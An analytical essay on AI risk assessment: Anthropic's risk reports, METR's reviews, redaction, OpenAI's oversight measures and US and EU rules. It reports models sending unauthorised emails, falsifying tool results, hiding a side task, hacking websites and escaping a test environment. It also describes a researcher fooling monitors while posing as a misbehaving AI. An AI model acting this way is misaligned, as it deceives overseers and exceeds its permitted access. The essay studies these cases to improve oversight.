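In the sabotage section, Anthropic first describes the model without deployment safeguards, then adds them. The first description is close to Srivastava's version of inherent risk, which counts training as part of the model. But the summary rates each threat only once, with safeguards in place. For known weapons, that rating must depend heavily on the safeguards, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. With a separate rating for inherent risk, readers could have seen how much they had to trust the safeguards.

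The argument about sabotage rests on four claims. Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. And it can't reason silently or carry out long plans well enough to do ambitious harm while Anthropic is monitoring it.

The test results are informative only if the model can't fool the testers, because a model that could fool them would also pass. The claim about training rests partly on the previous model, Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing warning signs. Anthropic accepts that this reasoning works only if the new model closely resembles the old one and isn't dramatically more capable. The argument is therefore weakest just after a large jump in capability, when a reader would most want reassurance.

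Some of the evidence for the claim about training also came from an AI. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 detailed information about the company's tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for success, and asked it to rate how strongly each task might encourage a model to seek power. Of the tasks it successfully rated, none scored above 18 out of 100. An earlier Claude model was therefore helping to judge whether its successor's training was safe. Jackson and colleagues are concerned about the same circularity in using language models for risk estimates.

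Anthropic also disclosed evidence that weakens its case. In rare instances, Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and it sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. When testers told it to do a suspicious side task during ordinary work, it was significantly better than earlier models at avoiding attention. Anthropic found this last result concerning but didn't think it undermined the other conclusions, a judgment readers can dispute because the result was published.

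The February report also goes further than the pilot in assessing whether the risk is acceptable. For each threat, Anthropic considers the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and its position lets it do other beneficial things. Anthropic both chose this standard of acceptability and judged whether it had met it.

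### An argument that METR found inadequate

METR agreed with the "very low" rating for automated research but not with the argument for it. In its original review, METR wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to this kind of question are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Correcting that mistake wouldn't have changed much by itself, but readers of the published summary had no way to find this kind of error.

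METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had left out a route to harm, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all the work alone. If a model lets each researcher run five times as many experiments, progress may accelerate even if the model can't replace any of them. Evidence that full automation is far away doesn't rule this out, and this gap in the argument became important later in the year.

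METR accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields. This is reasonable evidence about risk from a model already in use, but a company doesn't have it before deployment, so the same reasoning couldn't support a decision about whether to release a model.

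METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends reading the original review, since it covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

### "Very low, but higher"

Later in 2026, Anthropic updated its assessment for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is useful because it gives the direction of change, but it doesn't give the size. A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% and a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% could both fit the description.

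Anthropic added that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low. Readers could take the first version of this statement to mean that Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risks low. A critic argued that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had such a path if AI progressed as fast as Anthropic expected. The critic defined an achievable path as one with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk from the company below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would assess it in advance.

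One of the people responsible for the document replied that the sentence referred only to the alignment failures found in Mythos Preview. Anthropic then rewrote the sentence to claim a path to "significant improvement" on at least those failures. The rating for the current model didn't change, but Anthropic withdrew a much broader reassurance about the future. The exchange helped partly because the critic had stated what "low" would have to mean.

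### Assessments of other developers

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, discussed earlier, is the most similar document from another developer. Several assessments covering OpenAI come from METR rather than the company. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. An AI system read the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The system also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A false answer could therefore have weakened the whole assessment, even if METR had run every test correctly.

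A second assessment covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, and METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies regularly. Both OpenAI assessments came early enough to inform the decision to release, unlike the pilot report on Opus 4. The OpenAI assessments also focused on what the model could do, so they were closer to the first of the three questions, about the harm possible without controls.

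METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first attempt to assess whole companies. It was a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and examined non-public evidence about the companies' controls. It organised its findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company would stop them). These categories roughly match the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments.

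METR also tested a control directly by having a researcher spend weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to a progress report by METR (2026). But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models, whose reasoning the company can monitor, to do the same.

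This conclusion relies on models having to write down their plans. A model that could plan an attack without putting anything suspicious in its reasoning could succeed with modest effort, as the researcher did. The control argument therefore isn't independent of the claim that models can't reason silently, and it fails if that claim is false.

### Why did "very low" become "low"?

Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report covers an unnamed model, "Model 2", that the company planned to use only internally and that a safety case for a product might not have mentioned. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

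The section on misaligned models has a structure much like the calculation in the previous section. Anthropic divides the risk into harm from misalignment it knows about, from unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind:

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

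Anthropic then estimates the terms of the formula in words rather than numbers. It argues, for instance, that unknown misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from the narrower kind. Mowshowitz agrees that the formula is correct, but doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities in it.

The argument consists of eight claims, the most important being that the models have no strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. It would then be a shared cause of failure, like the stolen password in the previous section.

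The claims alone would imply very low risk. Anthropic rated the risk "low" instead because it had become less certain. This adjusts for confidence in the case, but in words rather than numbers. Mowshowitz agrees with the adjustment, though he disputes several of the claims. He is more sceptical that the eight listed pathways adequately represent the danger. If Anthropic designs its safeguards around those eight, showing that they work against the eight is little evidence that they would work against a ninth.

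He also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI. This is strong evidence against relying on the absence of past warning signs, because the company had recorded these signs but had not looked for them.

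Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Its February rating for chemical and biological weapons had relied on those classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the result as a retroactive downgrade of the assessment for known weapons. A reviewer could have accepted every step of the February argument and still been wrong, because the argument assumed that a control was present where it wasn't. The Nimrod's safety case made the same mistake about fire suppression.

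The report also lists incidents that make Anthropic look careless. The company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one case had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it could have kept quiet. These disclosures support Greenblatt's argument for publishing evidence of danger, although outsiders cannot tell what the company left out.

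Two months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A reviewer who reads only the internal report can find a bad inference, but wouldn't discover that Anthropic had a fact wrong, such as the state of the classifiers.

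### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's most disputed claim was about the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main products and systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

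METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

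The public report's wording was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97. But nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the evidence didn't show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. The public report gave Anthropic's decision to call the figure less than 2 but left out the uncertainty that made that decision debatable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development.

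On the same day, METR published a much larger study of Anthropic, for which it had spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Staff told them that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was not yet fully autonomous. METR had accused the February report of overlooking the harm that could come from this kind of assistance.

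The best published evidence that research has doubled in speed is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone can't establish the doubling, so METR's conclusion depended partly on evidence it wasn't allowed to publish.

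### What redaction hides

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify findings that depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

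Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that concerned METR.

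The second reason is serious, because a list of the techniques that had doubled Anthropic's speed would be valuable to every competitor. But it can also justify hiding almost any strong evidence of acceleration, and the company that benefits from secrecy decides what to hide. If a government or a second group of reviewers, also bound to secrecy, saw the full evidence, they could check METR's reasoning without the techniques being published.

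Redaction weakened other assessments much less. The four companies studied in early 2026 approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. They withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR marked. Evidence about monitoring is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to build better models faster. Outsiders may therefore find the risks from rapid progress hardest to check, because the evidence of danger is often also a trade secret.

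When readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely on METR's independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of the acceleration study received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed the offer and now requires people in that position to withdraw from the work. This doesn't suggest that the finding is wrong, but readers with the data wouldn't have to consider METR's independence.

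OpenAI published research on acceleration later in November, with richer data. On a similar measure, it found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. The two companies may have been progressing at different rates, but outsiders can't investigate the difference properly while most of the best evidence about one of them is secret.

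### Did the reviews change anything?

METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the overall level of risk in the pilot and in both reviews of the automated research sections. As a result of METR's reviews, Anthropic changed its training after the pilot and prepared corrections to the February report, and the public learned that research was accelerating more than the August report had suggested.

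The agreement is some evidence that the ratings were reasonable, since METR saw non-public material and was willing to criticise Anthropic's arguments. It is weaker evidence than several independent reviews would be, because the same small organisation did most of the reviewing. These models were also fairly easy cases. A reviewer who thinks a model isn't yet capable of causing a catastrophe can accept a "very low" rating even if the argument for it is poor, as METR did in February. With a more dangerous model, the same flaws could be a reason to reject the rating.

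Some of the largest corrections came from facts about Anthropic's own systems, such as the classifier gap and the unintended internet access. Anthropic disclosed both, but an outsider allowed to inspect the systems might have found them sooner than one who could only read reports.

### Can anyone test "very low"?

The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a rating was right. Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and another thinks the true risk is 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% if the first is right and 95% if the second is. It would take about 60 such years for the evidence to favour the first estimate by 20 to 1, and the models will be obsolete long before then.

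People can test the claims that support the rating much sooner. METR could count the survey answers and find the missing one, and someone could check whether a classifier was running. The claim about a factor of 2 was specific enough for METR to compare it with a calculation within three months, which it could not have done with a claim that AI had made research "somewhat" faster. The result of the comparison was too close to settle the matter.

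A company can make its risk rating more testable by giving a range of probabilities and describing what evidence would change it. Anthropic did part of this for severity in its February report. The sabotage section prioritizes actions that could greatly raise the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. If that chance were 2%, an increase of half would raise it to 3%. But the section's overall rating gives the likelihood of sabotage only as "very low but not negligible". Two reviewers could accept that description even if one put the likelihood at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000.

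## Who should write, review and act on each document, and when?

When a rating is as vague as "very low", it matters a lot who chose it and who could have rejected it. In the running example, the company selling the agent did nearly everything itself. It estimated the danger, chose the controls, argued that they work and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. These jobs need different knowledge, so someone who does one well may be a poor choice for another.

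### Dividing the work

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues propose a division of roles for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The writer of a safety case, who never approves it, sends it to a red team, which tries to find flaws in it. The red team either returns the case with criticism or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it.

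This process starts with a finished argument, so it leaves out whoever estimated the inherent risk beforehand. With that job and the risk case added, the work on the agent might look like this:

| Job | Good candidates | Poor candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the inherent risk | Capability testers and outside cybersecurity experts | The team whose launch depends on the answer |
| Argue that the agent is safe | The engineers who build and run the controls | Consultants who have never used the agent |
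| Argue that it isn't | Independent experts with full access to the agent | Anyone who reports to those engineers |
| Estimate the residual risk and argue that it is acceptable | The testers and engineers together | The sales team |
| Accept or refuse the residual risk | A named director, or a regulator | The author of any of the documents |

The engineers should write the safety case, despite their obvious interest in its conclusion, because they know where the controls are. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong partly because the people who maintained the aircraft had no part in it. Independence matters more for reviewing the safety case and acting on it.

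The larger the risk, the more senior the person who gives final approval needs to be. In British defence projects, staff compare each estimated risk with criteria for what is tolerable, and the result determines which level of management may accept it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation*. Under a similar rule, a team leader at the company might accept the risk that the agent wipes a test database, but only the chief executive could accept a risk to hospitals. In many cases, the people involved should also take account of regulators and users, according to the ministry's companion guide, *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*. Hospital patients are neither, so someone would have to be assigned to represent them.

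The company should bear the burden of proof, so the agent stays off the market if the decision-maker can't tell whether the argument is sound. OpenAI has a similar rule for its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the model was doing something dangerous. Holding back a product would cost a company far more than such a pause, so it would be under much greater pressure to ignore the rule.

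### Why the inherent estimate should come first

The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 1 DCOP105 Safety Risk Management* (2026) sets a fixed order for risk management tasks: hazard identification, hazard analysis, risk estimation, evaluation against the criteria, risk reduction and acceptance. In the general risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before any of these tasks.

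A company that estimates inherent risk early can see how much work it has ahead. In the earlier calculation, increasing the inherent risk from 0.2% to 2% per year raised the required confidence in the argument from 51% to 97%. A company that learns this before it designs the controls can pay for better tests and outside reviewers. If it finds out a week before launch, it has to choose between a long delay and a weak argument. OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that the company's safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek. Such a policy works only if someone assesses the risk before setting the requirements.

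A late estimate is also easy to fit to the conclusion. Suppose the company has already built its controls, which let through 2% of attacks, and reviewers are 90% confident in its argument. Only then does it ask an analyst for the inherent risk. With the inherent risk as the fallback, the total risk meets the threshold if:

inherent risk ≤ threshold / (1 − 0.98 × confidence) = 0.1% / (1 − 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85%

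The plausible range for the inherent risk was 0.5% to 5%. An estimate of 0.8% would allow the launch, and 2% would stop it. Both are defensible, so an analyst could give the company the answer it wants without lying. An analyst who estimated the risk months earlier wouldn't have known which answer the company wanted.

The order needs some flexibility because controls create new hazards, which nobody can assess before the controls exist. The agent may also improve while the company is still writing the safety case. The Ministry of Defence treats risk acceptance as a continuing process, but wants the people involved to agree early in the project on how they will accept risks.

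A practical compromise is to date the first estimate, keep it on file and record a reason for every change. It would be reasonable to lower the estimate from 2% to 0.8% because new tests showed that the agent fails against real hospital software. The same change would look suspicious if it came a week after reviewers rejected the safety case, with no new evidence, and a reader could see that from the record.

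The safety case comes next, because the risk case needs its evidence on how often the controls fail. The experts arguing against the agent should start at the same time as the engineers arguing for it. If the experts don't see the case until it is finished, the company has little time to fix the problems they find.

### Who has the final say?

The developer can decide alone, it can let outsiders review its argument, or a regulator can decide.

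A developer that decides alone can act quickly and knows its system best. OpenAI's framework works roughly this way. In September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that it also covers external audits.

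A former US government official who negotiated security agreements with companies compared the accord with the standard for those agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The official points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A company could therefore skip an audit without breaking a promise.

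Under the second arrangement, the developer still decides, but outsiders examine its argument. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible.

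Apollo's work is the closest to an outside test of a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Six people have four months to do this. Transluce will study how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and will see the company's safety case documents. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to review.

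OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report, lists the restrictions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its first assessment covers a single training run. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

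The terms for publication are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important that it can't confirm independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal, but readers wouldn't know whether the missing information was a minor detail or a reason to stop the model.

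A regulator can decide for every company at once and has no product to sell. Nuclear power and offshore oil already work this way. AI regulators would need many more experts than they have now, and a slow approval could keep a useful agent from the hospitals that need it. A regulator that has approved a system may also be reluctant to admit a mistake later.

The right arrangement probably depends on the inherent risk. With the earlier threshold of 0.1%, an agent whose inherent risk is below that level meets the threshold even without its controls, so the company can reasonably decide alone once someone independent has checked the estimate. At 0.5%, the company needs an argument that deserves 82% confidence, and outside reviewers could tell it whether it has one. At 2% or more, there is very little room for error, and the people at risk have a strong claim that someone who doesn't profit from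 the launch should make the decision. This system would give companies another reason to report a low inherent risk, so that estimate would need independent checking more than anything else.

### What current rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to requiring all three documents. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show they comply by following the code's safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led. The European Commission notes the chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

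A company that signs the EU's code of practice has to specify criteria for accepting systemic risk, estimate the risks from its model and determine whether they are acceptable. It then decides whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, before placing the model on the market. In the report, it has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report is very close to a risk case, but the company chooses the criteria and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

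California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each company must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

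The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident or require a company to argue that its model is safe. It bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that honestly and reasonably rated its risk "very low" wouldn't have broken this rule, even if it then caused a disaster.

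In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that closely align the state's RAISE Act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large companies also need a current disclosure statement on file before they may develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but contains no evidence about safety.

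In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to stop 95% of attacks.

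Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements to give auditors access and publish audit results.

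Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes operate as intended. An auditor of this kind could have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers if Anthropic had promised in its framework to run them everywhere. But the auditor could also confirm that the agent's company tests its filter every month, as promised, without asking whether a filter that misses 10% of attacks is good enough.

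| Rule | Estimate of risk | Decision to accept the risk | Argument | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Yes | Yes, using the company's own criteria | Yes, in a report to the AI Office | No annual audit of compliance |
| California SB 53 | An assessment, but no probability | A described review process, with no standard for acceptable risk | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No | No |
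| Illinois SB 315 | An assessment | A framework for managing the risk | No general safety case | Yes, every year from 2028 |

None of the four requires a company to estimate inherent risk separately from residual risk, so a regulator reading a reassuring summary can't tell whether the model is weak or the company is relying heavily on its controls.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen to do

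OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get it. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring (control arguments). As the model's access grows, its own good behaviour (trustworthiness) becomes more important.

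The weak point is that review of the decision is optional, which makes it a much smaller obstacle than a required review. OpenAI writes that its safety group "may" review these determinations, under the oversight of a board committee.

OpenAI also enforces approval of some of its safety cases automatically. Since November 2026, every research job involving AI agents has had to be linked to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central system called Control Room checks a job's authorisation each time it requests output from a model, and no job can get output if Control Room stops working. If the company withdraws authorisation, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. Control Room doesn't check the reasoning in a safety case, so a job could still run under an approved case that is wrong.

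OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes real safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors. So an "approved safety case" at OpenAI may not yet meet a nuclear inspector's standard for one.

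Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied more on regular risk reports about the whole company. Anthropic writes each report and decides whether to continue, although its board and trust must approve some of the reports. It has also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and that pledge led Altman to make his own.

A company-wide report can cover internal models, but it is less tied to particular decisions, since a report published in August can't stop something the company did in March. OpenAI's reviews come before each step, but readers learn less about what the reviewers saw. A company could do both by holding a review before each step and including the results in a public company-wide report.

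### What counts as "before deployment"?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment. No customer had access to the model, so even a perfect safety case prepared for its launch would have come too late to prevent the harm.

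Afterwards, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down, preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with critical abilities needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have such abilities, and a rule that depends on a capability threshold can't protect anybody until someone notices that the model may have crossed it.

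Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and that the new security standards significantly delayed OpenAI's research. A company that isn't under public scrutiny therefore has good commercial reasons to wait until launch to adopt such measures.

The American laws let the company use the agent internally before publishing a report on its risks. California and New York define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating it. If the company lets its own engineers use the agent from 1 January and starts selling it on 1 July, the public report isn't due until July. But the company's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how the company reviews those risks before using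 a model "extensively". The company also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. It can specify another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

These summaries are confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements. Confidentiality is easy to justify when a summary describes security weaknesses, but it also prevents anyone outside government from comparing the summary with what the company later publishes.

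The definition of a reportable incident also leaves a gap. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in both laws involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage might fit none of them. California has instead sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A lawsuit can punish a company and may deter others, but it starts after the harm.

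Company policies have had the same gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's and the EU's rules. The framework applied OpenAI's risk assessment process to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which a model could use tools, and it had cut frontier training off from the live internet.

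"Before deployment" should therefore mean before each increase in what a system can reach, starting with its first test. This complicates the order of the documents, because estimating an agent's inherent risk requires testing what it can do, and in July the danger came from the test itself. Before testing, the company needs a provisional estimate based on earlier models and smaller training runs, and it should deliberately err on the high side. It also needs a short safety case for the test, covering what the agent could reach if it escaped and who would notice. For the agent that finds security flaws, the first claim in that safety case would be that nothing connects the test network to a real hospital, and somebody other than the testers should check the cables.
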